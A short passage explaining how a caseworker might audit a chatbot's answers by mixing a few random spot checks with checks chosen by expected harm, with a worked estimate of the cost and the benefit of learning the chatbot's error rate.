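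Checking a few answers at random can reveal such mistakes. If the caseworker chose three of the 15 checks at random and the other 12 by expected harm, the checks would prevent about $1,190 of harm per batch of 60 answers, assuming the estimates were correct. That is about $110 less than if all 15 were chosen by expected harm, but the caseworker would gradually learn how often the chatbot is wrong about subjects that would otherwise never be checked.
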